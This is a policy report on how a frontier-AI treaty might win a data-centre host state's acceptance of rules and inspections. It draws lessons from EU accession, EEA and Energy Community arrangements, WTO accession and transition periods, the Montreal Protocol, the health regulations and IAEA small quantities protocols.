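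Sharing the benefits would answer the complaint about access more directly. Stauffacher suggests regional computing centres and help with adapting open models to local languages. The host state could start by requiring its data centre to reserve 1 percent of its capacity, or 1,000 chips, for local universities and hospitals. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* objects to the assumption that more access is always a benefit, and calls AI a "brittle and risky technology". A government should therefore be free to take its share in another form, such as money or trained staff.

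States could also inspect each other's data centres. Brazil and Argentina have inspected each other's nuclear facilities through a joint agency since 1991. The United States is unlikely to admit the host state's officials to an American data centre soon. Germany and Kenya, which both signed the Call for Control, might be more willing, and a few of the thirty officials could train there before anyone inspected the data centre at home.

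## Whether states accept a complete rulebook and outside supervision

Dozens of governments have accepted long rulebooks they did not write so that they could join the European Union, trade inside its market or enter the World Trade Organization (WTO). Some also accepted foreign supervision, and a few refused. Most of these rules concern trade and ordinary regulation, where one country's failure seldom endangers everyone else. The record is therefore better evidence of what governments will agree to than of how strict an AI regime needs to be.

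### Countries waiting to join the EU

EU leaders set the conditions of membership at Copenhagen in 1993, when formerly communist countries were asking to join. A candidate needs stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities, and a market economy that can withstand competition inside the EU. It must also be able to take on the obligations of membership, including the whole acquis, the body of EU law. At Madrid in 1995 the leaders added that candidates had to adapt their administrations, since laws that officials cannot apply are of little use to the other members. The EU has made administrative capacity a condition of entry for three decades.

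Candidates for EU membership cannot bargain over the content of EU law (the acquis), only over when and how they adopt it, and they sometimes obtain transition periods. UNN's *The EU opens the way for Ukraine to the final negotiating clusters* (2026) describes the first step, screening, in which the European Commission compares the candidate's laws with EU law across 33 chapters in six clusters. This comparison leads to benchmarks, specific reforms that the candidate has to complete. The member states then decide unanimously whether to open or close each part of the talks. Chapters are closed only provisionally. The EU can return to them and keeps monitoring how the candidate applies the rules, as The Brussels Times' *Montenegro nears EU accession goal as two more negotiation chapters closed* (2026) explains. A candidate therefore accepts years of outside supervision before it receives the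 main reward, membership.

The Commission published its latest annual review on 4 November 2026. The table draws on summaries of it in The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress* and Calea Europeană's *Extinderea UE* (2026). Montenegro's figure is updated to 19 November.

| Candidate | State of the talks | Target for finishing them | Main obstacle |
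|---|---|---|---|
| Montenegro | 25 of 33 chapters provisionally closed | End of 2026 | Croatian claims dating from the 1990s |
| Albania | All clusters open, conditions met for closing four chapters | 2027 | More work on all the remaining chapters |
| Moldova | Four of six clusters open | Early 2028 | A link to Ukraine's talks |
| Ukraine | Four of six clusters open | End of 2028 | The war, and benchmarks on the rule of law |
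| Serbia | No substantive progress | Depends on the new government | Decline in rights and democratic standards |

Montenegro has been negotiating to join the EU since 2012. It closed 13 chapters in 2026, according to Infobae's *Montenegro concluye negociaciones de fiscalidad y política regional* (2026), which means it had closed only 12 in all the previous years. One likely reason is that membership became credible again. In its 2025 review the European Commission called enlargement "a realistic possibility" for the first time since its 2010–2014 term. In 2026 it presented a financial package for Montenegro's accession, setting out how the country would move from pre-accession aid to the EU's internal funds. But Montenegro had also spent years on reforms it needed to complete before it could close most chapters, so the timing does not prove that credibility caused the increase.

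Montenegro has hurried the last stretch of its accession to the EU. In February 2026 its parliament passed 25 EU-related laws, on subjects from covered bonds to organ transplants, in extraordinary sessions without a plenary debate, as European Western Balkans' *Montenegro Assembly adopts 25 EU-related laws* (2026) reports. More than 70 percent of Montenegrins support membership, according to the minister quoted in Report's *Montenegro closes 25 of 33 chapters in EU membership talks* (2026), so perhaps few of them mind. The host state could pass a law letting inspectors into the data centre in the same way, but the debate would then probably be delayed until the first inspector arrived.

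The EU's promise is still weaker than it looks, because any member can block it. The Irish minister who chaired the November talks said the Commission had found that Montenegro met every closing benchmark. Croatia still wants compensation for former prisoners of war, a search for fourteen missing people and a settlement over Croatian families' property, Infobae reports. Hungary repeatedly held up Ukraine's talks, partly over the rights of Ukraine's Hungarian minority. It dropped its veto on the last two clusters on 20 November, five weeks after Ukraine's parliament passed a law on minority education. Moldova also had to wait, because the EU had linked the two countries' talks, according to Digi24's *Pas important pentru parcursul european al Republicii Moldova și Ucrainei* (2026).

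North Macedonia, an EU candidate since 2005, has fared worst. It changed its name in 2019 to end a Greek veto, but France and then Bulgaria blocked its progress. Its parliament has not yet passed the constitutional amendments on minorities that the country agreed to in 2022, and its accession talks are stuck. Yet Calea Europeană reports that the country has become one of the best performers in the EU's Reform and Growth Facility, which pays Western Balkan governments as they complete agreed reforms. Modest rewards that arrive on time may keep a government working on reforms after it has stopped expecting a larger one. This is only one country, but the host state's ministers would probably reason the same way.

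Serbia shows that a government can accept the text of the rules at little political risk. The EU's enlargement commissioner, Marta Kos, noted that Serbian law remained well aligned with EU law while freedom of expression, academic freedom and public administration got worse, according to Sada El-Balad's *مفوضة أوروبية* (2026). Copying a directive on railway contracts does not threaten a government's hold on power the way independent courts and a free press might. A student-led list won the October elections, and its government may hold a referendum on accession, according to headlines in The New Union Post's *2026 Enlargement Package is one of the most ambitious ever* (2026).

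In October the European Commission proposed new safeguards for future EU enlargements and more integration before membership. The New Union Post's *What is (and is not) in the pre-enlargement policy reviews* (2026) stresses that these proposals are not legally binding. If member states adopt them, Montenegro may have to accept closer supervision after joining than earlier entrants did.

### AI law in the candidate countries

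The AI Act is part of the acquis, the body of EU law, so every candidate country has accepted it in principle, but few have got much further. Desmarais (2025) found in *Here are the digital changes EU candidate countries are making* that Albania, Moldova, Serbia and Ukraine all had AI strategies but no AI legislation in November 2025. The law firm CMS reports in *AI laws and regulation in Serbia* that Serbia has no formal draft AI law in public procedure and no timetable for one.

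Moldova and Ukraine are preparing more actively. In April 2026, Moldova set up an interministerial body whose priorities include designating a national AI authority. The government wants most of the legal and institutional work done by the end of 2027, according to Ciobanu, in *#EUexplained. Artificial Intelligence*. Ukraine is starting with guidance and voluntary compliance, hoping to build capacity before binding rules arrive, according to the International Bar Association's *Regulation of artificial intelligence*. Its digital ministry said a working group would draft a law during 2026, according to The Public's *Ukraine is drafting a specific law on artificial intelligence*.

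Ukrainian companies would bear much of the cost. European Pravda's *What regulatory changes in AI should Ukraine prepare for?* (2026) cites an estimate that compliance could cost businesses tens of millions of euros over three to five years if 10 to 15 percent of Ukrainian AI companies develop high-risk models. For most other companies, compliance would mostly take time and discipline. The estimate excludes state spending on regulators.

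A candidate for EU membership has good reasons to wait, so these delays should not be read as refusals. Montenegro's new data protection law shows one such reason. The law follows the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and applies from March 2027. But until Montenegro joins the EU, the law does not recognise the EU's list of countries with adequate data protection or its standard contracts for sending data abroad. The Montenegrin regulator cannot write its own standard contracts either, because the Commission would have to approve them and can do so only for a member. Mondaq's *GDPR Comes To Montenegro* warns companies to prepare for this gap. Because Montenegro copied the rule faithfully, some companies may for a time find it harder to send data abroad than they did under the old law.

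The AI Act also keeps changing. A candidate country that had copied the 2024 text would have had to revise it after the EU amended the Act in July 2026. A frontier AI rulebook would probably change even faster, so the host state would do better to pass a short law that refers to the current international standard than to copy the standard into its own statute.

Krivokapić and Muftić observe that incumbents in some candidate countries benefit politically from having no rules in certain fields, which gives those governments a reason to wait. They also think outside pressure and incentives may matter as much as a country's own priorities, which supports the case for conditionality.

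### Countries that take the rules without joining

Norway and Iceland have adopted most of the EU's single-market law since 1994 under the European Economic Area agreement, and Liechtenstein has done so since 1995. In return, their companies can trade in most of the single market on equal terms. Officials from the three countries can comment on EU proposals, but their governments cannot vote on them.

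The three countries accepted outside supervision on condition that the EU did not do the supervising. Negotiators first planned a joint court that would include EU judges, but the EU's Court of Justice objected in 1991, so they settled on two separate bodies. The three countries belong to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), and the EFTA Surveillance Authority investigates them and can take them to the EFTA Court. Their governments appoint the authority's members and the judges. The court follows EU case law closely but cannot fine a state. Governments in the host state's position could copy this by appointing a joint inspectorate and binding it to the common AI standard. They might find such an inspectorate easier to accept, though other members would want some check on how strict it was.

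An EEA country may refuse a new EU law, but the EU can then suspend the part of the EEA agreement that the law affects. In practice, governments delay. Norway's government announced in 2011 that it would refuse an EU directive on postal services, but a later government accepted it, and it took proper effect in 2016, six years late. A 2002 EU rule on modified foods became part of Icelandic law only in 2025. *Բրյուսելը նախազգուշացնում է ԵՏԳ երկրներին* (2026), published on the Armenian site mitk.am, gives both examples and reports that the backlog of EU acts awaiting adoption rose from 506 in 2014 to a record 671. In September a Commission official warned Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein that they had to do more to honour the agreement, according to Euractiv's *Les pays de l'EEE dans le collimateur de Bruxelles pour leur retard*.

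The backlog looks less alarming because it has grown more slowly than the number of new acts. EFTA recorded 807 new acts in 2025, compared with 300 to 400 a year a decade earlier. The old backlog equaled 15 to 20 months of new law, and the present one equals about ten. The EEA countries have apparently become faster at adopting rules, but the backlog is still growing because the EU produces so many more.

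The AI Act is part of that backlog. Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026) reports that Norway's AI law was still not in place in August 2026, when most of the Act was about to apply in the EU. *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 30 October the government began consulting on the EU's July amendments. Norway has money and a capable civil service, so a shortage of either can hardly be the main cause of the delay. If Norway needs more than two years to adopt an AI law it does not want to refuse, 120 days looks very short for the host state.

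In August 2026, Icelanders rejected further talks on EU membership, which could have led to their having a vote on the EU rules they adopt. Their prime minister concluded that most people were content with the present arrangement. Voters may have been thinking more about fishing than about EU regulations, but they evidently found it tolerable to adopt rules without a vote on them.

The Energy Community is a closer match for the host state, because its non-EU members had far weaker administrations than Norway's. These members include six Western Balkan countries, Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia. Under a treaty in force since 2006, they adopt EU law on electricity and gas, with related rules on competition, the environment and renewable energy. They gained a place in a larger energy market, help in attracting investment and closer ties with the EU, without having to adopt the rest of EU law.

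A secretariat in Vienna, financed largely by the EU, monitors these countries and opens cases against them. Ministers, rather than a court, decide whether a country has broken the treaty, and they can suspend some of its rights for a serious and persistent breach. New EU energy laws apply to these countries only after the Commission proposes them and the ministers adopt them by majority, often with later deadlines. Each country therefore has a vote on extending these laws to it, but no part in writing them.

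Members of the Energy Community accepted a complete rulebook for one sector, which is roughly what Trager and colleagues propose for AI. They also had a practical reason to connect their energy systems to the EU's. In March 2022, about three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, European grid operators connected Ukraine's and Moldova's grids to their own. Years of technical preparation had made the connection possible, and no payment could have replaced that preparation at such short notice.

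Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia accepted a wider set of rules in the association agreements they signed with the EU in 2014. The agreements list several hundred EU laws, most with a deadline. The EU cut most of its tariffs early but tied other benefits to progress. For instance, it agreed to open its public contracts to the three countries in stages, as each adopted the matching EU rules. Joint committees supervise the agreements. If a trade dispute depends on the meaning of EU law, the arbitrators must ask the EU's Court of Justice for a binding ruling. The three governments accepted this even though they have no judge on the court.

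Two governments backed out of such agreements before signing, and Russia had leverage over both. Armenia relied on Russia for its defence, and in September 2013 its president dropped a finished agreement and chose the Russian-led customs union. Two months later, after Russia had obstructed Ukrainian exports, President Viktor Yanukovych suspended Ukraine's plan to sign. Protesters drove him from power within about three months, and his successors signed. An AI regime could face similar competition if China's new AI organisation offered the host state computing power and models without inspections.

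### The terms of joining the WTO

Members of the WTO accept nearly all of its agreements as a single package. Newcomers usually have to accept more, because the founding treaty admits them on terms "to be agreed" with the organisation. Any existing member can join the working party that examines an applicant's laws, and can also bargain with the applicant directly over tariffs and services. The applicant then has to give every member the best terms that any of them obtained. In practice members decide by consensus, so each can hold out for more.

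China negotiated for fifteen years before joining the World Trade Organization in 2001. It promised to apply its trade rules uniformly across the country, translate its trade laws, let independent tribunals review officials' decisions and abolish export taxes on all but 84 products. For twelve years, other members could restrict surges of Chinese goods more easily than the normal rules allow. China also accepted annual reviews of its compliance for eight years and a final review in the tenth year, which no other member faced.

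In return, China gained more certainty that American tariffs on its goods would stay low. Before accession, Congress could challenge them every year. Some Chinese leaders also wanted foreign commitments that would help them overcome opposition to reform at home. The case shows that a large and proud state will accept unusual supervision for a reward it cannot get elsewhere. It is much weaker evidence of what China would accept for AI today, because the country now has its own AI developers and an economy many times larger.

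Least developed countries, the UN's poorest category, have also found it hard to join the World Trade Organization. Cambodia needed ten years, Laos more than fifteen and Vanuatu seventeen. When ministers approved Cambodia's terms in 2003, its commerce minister complained that they went far beyond what suited a country at its level of development, but accepted them anyway. Vanuatu came close to joining in 2001, held back over the terms and joined in 2012.

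In 2002, WTO members adopted guidelines that asked them to show restraint in their demands on least-developed countries applying to join. Ten years later they added numerical benchmarks, such as an average ceiling of 50 percent on farm tariffs, to give applicants a rough idea of what to expect. Comoros still took seventeen years and Timor-Leste about eight, and both joined in 2024. There are too few cases to tell whether the guidelines shortened the process. The guidelines could limit what richer members demanded, but applicants still needed new laws and people trained to apply them.

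Some evidence suggests that hard terms are worth accepting. In *The Value of Making Commitments Externally*, Tang and Wei (2009) used a data set of countries' policy commitments to study growth and investment after they joined the WTO or its predecessor, GATT. Many former colonies had entered GATT almost automatically, whereas later applicants had to undertake real reforms. They found that joining tended to raise incomes, but only in countries that had gone through a rigorous accession. The commitments were especially helpful in countries with poor governance.

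One argument is that an outside commitment makes a government's promises more believable. Investors may doubt that a weak government will keep a new law, but they can worry less if other countries are entitled to object when it changes that law. On this view, lighter terms might deprive the host state of valuable credibility. For example, an operator planning a second data centre might prefer a country whose access to chips is secure because outsiders have checked its controls.

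Governments that accept strict terms may already be more determined to reform, in which case some of their later growth would have come anyway. Also, Tang and Wei measured economic results, but a country can attract investment without enforcing every rule it has accepted. An operator who wants to avoid scrutiny would look for weak oversight, contrary to what the theory predicts.

### Switzerland and Georgia

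Swiss voters rejected membership of the European Economic Area (EEA) on 6 December 1992 by 50.3 percent to 49.7 percent, and most cantons also voted against it. Switzerland then negotiated separate agreements with the EU for individual sectors, and often copied EU rules voluntarily because its exporters needed them. The EU came to dislike this arrangement, which had no general system for updating the rules or settling disputes, and pressed for a common framework. Negotiators had a draft by 2018.

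The Swiss government abandoned the draft in May 2021 after the two sides failed to agree on protection for Swiss wages, the rights of EU citizens living in Switzerland and state subsidies. The role of the EU's Court of Justice also made it hard to win support for the draft within Switzerland. The EU responded by letting its recognition of Swiss medical-device approvals lapse and by denying Switzerland full participation in its main research programme. These measures were costly for manufacturers and universities, but Switzerland did not return to the old text.

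In December 2024, Swiss and EU negotiators agreed on a new package that deals with the main objections separately. Switzerland would take over new EU law in the sectors covered, but would decide on each act through its normal procedures, including referendums. If it refused one, the EU could respond with proportionate measures, and arbitrators would judge whether they were proportionate. The Court of Justice would interpret EU law when the arbitrators needed it to. Swiss authorities would still do most of the supervising in Switzerland. Voters can still reject the package, so it does not yet count as Swiss acceptance.

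Georgia's government refused for different reasons. Georgia became a candidate for EU membership in December 2023, and polls have long shown large majorities in favour. In May 2024 its parliament passed a law that makes organisations with substantial foreign funding register as serving a foreign power's interests. EU leaders said the accession process had in effect stopped. After a disputed election that autumn, the prime minister announced on 28 November that Georgia would not seek to open negotiations before the end of 2028, and would refuse EU budget grants until then.

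The EU had asked for fair elections, independent courts and room for critics. Meeting those demands could have removed the ruling party from power, and no plausible amount of aid would have made up for that. The Commission now calls Georgia "a candidate country in name only", according to The Brussels Times, though Kos maintains that the path to membership remains open if the authorities change course. Georgia rejected the demands that threatened its government but kept the economic benefits of staying in the Energy Community and its trade agreement with the EU.

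None of these refusals came mainly from a lack of enforcement capacity. Switzerland, Norway and Iceland have some of the best administrations in the world and could manage without joining. The governments of Georgia, Armenia and Ukraine feared losing power or Russian support. States with weak administrations have usually accepted the text and then taken a long time to carry it out. But the EU and WTO members only admit applicants that have made considerable progress, and a government that expects to fail may never apply. More states would probably have refused than the record shows.

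A data centre inspection threatens a host government less than a free election does. The threat might grow if a minister's relatives owned shares in the operator, or if the security services rented space in the data centre. Ministers would have less to fear from inspectors who looked only at chips, power use and training runs than from a body that could also investigate corruption.

### What an AI regime could offer

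The EU and WTO members could offer access to their own markets, but the countries most interested in frontier AI rules do not control the supply of chips, which the host state wants most. If they nevertheless offered it free use of 1,000 advanced chips, the offer would be worth about $17.5 million a year, assuming a rent of $2 per chip per hour. Adoption and enforcement cost $15 million in the earlier example, so the offer seems just large enough.

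The gain from complying is too small once the state's other sources of chips are counted. If the state has a 90 percent chance of receiving the chips by complying and a 30 percent chance of getting the same benefit without complying, its expected gain is $10.5 million. It would come out ahead only if its chance of getting them without complying were below about 4 percent. It already has 100,000 chips on its territory, which it obtained without joining a regime. The United States could credibly threaten a cut-off, but its government opposes the rules that the threat would support.

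Access to models has a similar weakness as a reward. The host state can download capable open-weight models for free, and American companies will sell it better ones. Only the most restricted models, such as those developers reserve for trusted security teams, could serve as a reward, and only if the developers or their governments agreed.

Security help is easier for the members to supply. They could warn the host state's banks and power companies about software flaws, send specialists after an attack and test foreign models on its behalf. Like the grid connection in 2022, such help could be worth far more in an emergency than it costs. But the members would find it hard to threaten to withhold this help, because if attackers broke into the host state's data centre, the members would want to help for their own protection, whether or not its government had kept the rules. Security help may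 therefore win goodwill and make inspections easier to accept, but it gives a government little reason to comply.

Business from the members' own companies is the most promising reward. Most of the data centre's machines serve customers abroad. If the EU, Canada, Singapore and others allowed their companies to train large models only in certified countries, the host state would gain business that it could lose with its certification. These governments could do this without American chips or consent. The value of this reward would depend on how many of the data centre's customers came from those countries, and there could be few at present.

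They would also have to prevent one member from delaying a qualified applicant over an unrelated dispute, as happens in the EU. The certifying body could apply a published test, and its decision would stand unless a large majority of members voted to overturn it. The rewards could also come in stages. The host state might get emergency security help when it passed the law giving inspectors a right of entry, paid training for its officials when the first inspection took place, and access to foreign customers when it was certified. Its government could then show voters some benefits long before it had completed all seven tasks.

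## What derogations and transition periods have done

Few governments that accept a complete rulebook apply all of it from the first day. They usually obtain a derogation from the most expensive parts, often as a transition period. Supporters of such exceptions expect weak states to use the time to reach the common standard, while critics expect them to ask for more time when it runs out. Both have happened under past treaties, and the outcome has depended a good deal on how negotiators wrote the exception.

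| Exception | Who asked for it | How long it lasts or lasted | What ends or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly EU environmental law | Countries joining in 2004 | Up to almost 12 years | Fixed dates |
| Free movement of workers in the EU | Existing members | Up to 7 years | A fixed date |
| WTO rules on intellectual property | Least developed countries | 1995 to 2034, so far | Leaving the category, or a date that members keep moving |
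| WTO rules on customs procedures | Each developing country for itself | Up to 23 years | Dates each country chose, some dependent on aid |
| Phase-out of CFCs, which destroy ozone | Developing countries | 10 years | Fixed dates, or high consumption |
| Capacity to detect disease outbreaks | Most of the world's states | Up to 4 extra years | A final date in 2016, which many missed |
| Most nuclear inspection rules | States with little nuclear material | No limit | More material, or a decision to build a nuclear facility |

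### Sewage works and workers in the EU

Ten countries joined the EU in May 2004. Article 2 of their *Act of Accession* made all existing EU law binding on them from that day, subject to conditions in the Act that included long lists of transition periods.

The most expensive rules to receive exceptions were environmental. The European Parliament's *The Enlargement Process of the EU* (2003) put the necessary investment at 80 to 100 billion euros, or 2 to 3 percent of the ten joining countries' GDP for years to come. The EU expected the countries to fund at least 90 percent of this themselves. Sewage treatment cost the most, an average of 235 euros per person, and all ten countries got extra time for it. Malta had until 2007, while Hungary, Latvia, Poland, Slovakia and Slovenia had until 2015.

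The EU refused some requests for transition periods. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *The Environmental Challenge of EU Enlargement in Central and Eastern Europe*, Lithuania asked to delay sewage treatment until 2015 but got only until 2009. Some candidates wanted more time on nitrates and groundwater, but the final list includes neither. Candidates also had to apply the framework laws on waste and air quality, and the rules on environmental impact assessment and public access to information, from the day they joined. The same was true of nature protection laws, apart from one exception for Malta on wild birds, even though the European Parliament study predicted that these laws would place a heavy burden on officials.

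The EU was therefore fairly generous with derogations and transition periods for countries that lacked pipes and power station filters, but much less so for countries that lacked administrators. It mostly expected candidates to fix problems like the host state's shortage of inspectors before they joined.

The exceptions granted in the EU's eastern enlargement have since expired (Schimmelfennig and Tekin 2023). Poland and Slovenia then had a full legal duty to treat their sewage, but some towns still lacked proper treatment, and the European Commission later took both countries to court. Poland was also allowed to restrict purchases of farmland by other EU citizens for twelve years. As that period ended in 2016, it introduced a law that made it hard for almost anyone except local farmers to buy farmland.

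Existing members demanded exceptions too. *Eastern Enlargement and Differentiated Integration* (2016) distinguishes exemption, which excuses new members from a duty, from discrimination, which withholds a right from them. In the best-known case of discrimination, existing members could keep out workers from the eight eastern newcomers for two years, then for three more, and then for a final two if their labour markets faced serious disturbance. Britain, Ireland and Sweden let the workers in at once. Germany and Austria used all seven years, until the end of April 2011. Bulgarians and Romanians faced similar limits after their countries joined in 2007. The treaty text published by the UK government lists free movement of persons among Romania's transitional measures.

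Winzen and Schimmelfennig, in *Explaining differentiation in European Union treaties*, attribute such demands to fears of economic disadvantage and of low administrative capacity in the new members. Members of an AI regime might have similar fears, and might at first refuse to let their companies train models in a newly certified country. The host state could probably accept this if the refusal had an end date. Bulgaria and Romania had no such date for joining the Schengen area, which has no routine border checks between its members. The European Commission judged them ready in 2011, but other governments kept objecting, and the two countries became full members only in January 2025.

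Permanent exceptions are few and mostly small. Malta may restrict purchases of second homes by people who have lived there for less than five years. Sweden, which joined in 1995, may sell snus, an oral tobacco that the EU bans elsewhere. Cyprus obtained a special sulphur dioxide limit for two power stations, and the European Parliament study gives no end date for it. An AI regime could allow similar exceptions where a local practice is unlikely to hurt anyone abroad, which would rule out exempting a data centre.

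### Two kinds of delay at the WTO

The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, took effect in January 1995 and gave least developed countries until January 2006 to apply most of it. Members later extended the deadline to July 2013. They argued over the terms of a second extension, to July 2021, before approving it unanimously, according to Managing IP's *Poorest countries granted TRIPs extension*. The third extension, recorded in the WTO's *Extension of the Transition Period Under Article 66.1* (2021), runs until July 2034, according to IISD's *WTO Members Endorse Extended TRIPS Transition Period for LDCs*.

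Least developed countries need to apply only Articles 3, 4 and 5 of TRIPS until 1 July 2034, as Mondaq's *Extension of TRIPS Transition Period for LDCs Until 1 July 2034* explains. Those articles chiefly forbid discrimination between nationals of different countries. A separate exemption for medicines lasts until 2033, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *LDC Pharma IP Waiver Until 2033 Approved By WTO TRIPS Council* (2015).

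Article 66.1 of the treaty requires the members' council to grant an extension when a least developed country makes a properly reasoned request. The conditions have also loosened. In 2005 members barred these countries from weakening the protection they already gave, but in 2013 they replaced the ban with a statement that the countries were determined to continue their progress. A country still loses the exemption when it leaves the least developed category. The South Centre (2021), an organisation of developing countries, regretted that the latest extension was shorter than the least developed countries had requested.

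Some least developed countries can protect patents. They make up most of the seventeen African states that share a patent office based in Cameroon. These governments wanted the freedom to choose whether to do so, particularly so that they could get cheap medicines. If Chad does not protect a patent, a foreign company loses some royalties, so other members could keep extending the deadline without much harm. They would have more to lose from thirty-nine years without inspections at a large data centre.

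The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, which came into force in 2017, aims to speed goods through customs. Each developing country sorts the agreement's duties into three categories. It must perform Category A duties immediately, or within a year if it is a least developed country. Category B duties start on a later date that the country chooses. Category C duties also start later, but depend on the country receiving aid. If it still lacks the capacity for a Category C duty after receiving aid, it does not have to perform that duty until it has the capacity.

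The Trade Facilitation Agreement had an overall implementation rate of 89 percent in June 2026, and 23 members had carried out about 160 measures early, according to Freight News' *Members discuss proposals under 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement* (2026). Aduana News' *Revisión 2026 del Acuerdo sobre Facilitación del Comercio* (2026) puts the February rate for developing and least developed countries at 83.7 percent. Members had by then made 364 requests for extra time, about three-quarters of them for Category C duties.

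Rates and implementation dates vary widely by country. The WTO's *Rate of implementation commitments* (2026) puts Samoa at 76.5 percent, with dates for the obligations it will meet with aid running to December 2040. The corresponding WTO page puts Burkina Faso at 58.8 percent, with dates running to December 2029.

These rates reflect what countries have committed to do more than what they have done. *Status and Outlook for National Trade Facilitation Committees* (2026), by the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, explains that the WTO database counts a duty as performed once its final date has passed, even if the country has formally reported that it hasn't performed it. UNCTAD compared the database with assessments in 26 developing and least developed countries. In 77 percent of cases a country had done less than the database implied, and in 12 percent it had done more. Those countries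 all used UNCTAD's monitoring software, so they may not be typical.

Other tests also cast doubt on the official figures. Countries must run enquiry points where traders can ask about import rules, but when UNCTAD sent an ordinary question to 124 of them, only 39 percent replied. A UN survey that checks for evidence of implementation found that it rose from 58 percent in 2019 to 71 percent in 2025. The survey covers a wider range of trade measures than the agreement, so its rates are not directly comparable with the WTO's, but they suggest that reform is happening more slowly than the official figures imply.

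Aid has also run short. The WTO's support facility approved six of 13 eligible applications for implementation grants in 2025, according to Freight News' *Members advance work on 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement* (2026). Because of its budget, it planned to spend 2026 managing the grants it had already approved and advising members. About a third of all Category C duties fall due between 2026 and 2030, so money may be short when members face the hardest part of the agreement.

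### The ozone deadline and the health deadline

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries a grace period that they could lose. Under UNEP's *Article 5*, a developing country could delay the controls for ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person each year. Officials could calculate consumption from production, imports and exports, so eligibility did not depend on anyone's opinion of the country's administration.

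Rich countries stopped producing and consuming CFCs, the chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, in 1996, apart from a few essential uses. Developing countries had to freeze consumption in July 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 percent by 2007 and end it by 2010 (Giri 2013, *The Montreal Protocol*). They had been given a ten-year grace period, but the gap grew to fourteen years because the Parties to the Montreal Protocol tied that period to the measures agreed in London in 1990, and rich countries later brought their own deadline forward.

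The rules also limited the reward for increasing production before the freeze. The Montreal Protocol's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* set the baseline for production cuts at a country's average for 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower.

By the mid-2010s governments had phased out more than 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the head of UNEP, the UN's environment agency. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund paid much of the developing countries' cost, and chemical companies had developed substitutes. Some richer countries without a grace period did worse. Russia, Ukraine and several of their neighbours warned in 1995 that they could not meet the 1996 deadline, and Russia kept producing CFCs until 2000, when it closed its last factories with the help of foreign money.

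Even the 2010 deadline did not end all production. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced around half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again soon after the discovery. The scientists could find the breach without Chinese records because they could measure the gas in the air, but a secret training run leaves no comparable trace.

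The International Health Regulations also set a firm date, but the duty was much harder to measure. Governments adopted the current version through the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2005, after the SARS epidemic. Every state had to build "core capacities" to detect, assess, report and respond to outbreaks by June 2012. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2015) reports that only 42 of 193 states said they had met the deadline. Another 118 asked for a two-year extension, and all of them got it.

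When that extension expired, 81 states asked for a second. By November 2014, 64 said they had the required capacities, and 48 had not told WHO what they intended to do. None of the 47 states in WHO's African region had met the original deadline, compared with 23 of 55 in its European region, according to a table published by ICAO. In November 2014, Ebola was spreading through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, where the epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

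WHO's review committee nevertheless advised granting every request for a second extension, including any that arrived later. Refusal would probably have achieved little, since it would not have supplied any laboratories. But the committee also complained that attention had gone to extending deadlines rather than expanding capacities. States assessed themselves, with varying reliability, and the weakest had received little help.

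The second extension ran out in 2016, and the regulations did not provide for a third. *Failure of core capacities under the WHO International Health Regulations*, a law article, reports that about two-thirds of states had failed to carry out the relevant measures and that no systematic monitoring supported the duties. The duty to notify WHO of serious outbreaks was better designed. It applied from 2007, so states had to report outbreaks even while they were still building the capacity to handle them.

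### Light inspection for states with little nuclear material

Many of the states that must accept IAEA inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty have little to inspect. From the 1970s, the agency therefore offered a small quantities protocol, which suspended most of the detailed rules for states with little or no nuclear material and none in a nuclear facility. By 2005, the protocol was in force with 76 states (IAEA 2005).

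The suspended rules included those that would have shown whether a state still qualified for the exemption. A state did not have to give the agency an initial report on its nuclear material, and inspectors had no right to check what it held. It could also hold small amounts without reporting them, as UN News' *UN atomic watchdog strengthens safeguards against diversion of nuclear material* explains. The exemption was supposed to end if the state acquired too much material, but the agency depended largely on the state to report that it had.

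Saudi Arabia drew attention to the problem in June 2005 by signing such a protocol three days into an IAEA board meeting that was discussing how to tighten these protocols. The Arms Control Association (2005) reports that the agency was then investigating whether the country had been a customer of the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan's nuclear smuggling network. In September the board declared the old text a weakness. According to VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, the protocol was too easy to qualify for and suspended too much.

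The IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) contains the revised small quantities protocol, which suspends most routine safeguards procedures for states with little nuclear material. A state with an existing or planned nuclear facility can no longer use the protocol. States that use it must report what material they have, allow inspections, and notify the agency as soon as they decide to build a facility. The suspension ends when they make that decision or exceed the protocol's limits on material.

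The board could change the terms it offered to new states, but changing an existing protocol required that state's agreement. In 2020 the agency's director general wrote to 31 states that still had the old text, according to the IAEA (2020). The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that by June 2025, 13 states still had the old text and 86 had the revised one. Saudi Arabia has given up its protocol altogether. The IAEA no longer draws conclusions about whether states with the old version are keeping their nuclear material in peaceful use. They lose some credibility as a result, but evidently not enough to make all of them act, since in June 2026 the EU was still urging the remaining states to update their protocols, according to the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

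An AI treaty could avoid such a delay by putting the terms of its exemptions in an annex that members can tighten by vote. The host state would want a say in that vote, and perhaps a year's notice of any change.

### Why some exceptions ended

Seven cases are too few to isolate the effect of any one feature, but fixed dates worked best where a state could not postpone them just by asking. EU transition periods are part of the accession treaty, so a country that wanted more time would have had to persuade the other members to reopen it. For an extension under the health regulations, a state needed only to give reasons and submit a plan, and some of the plans were incomplete.

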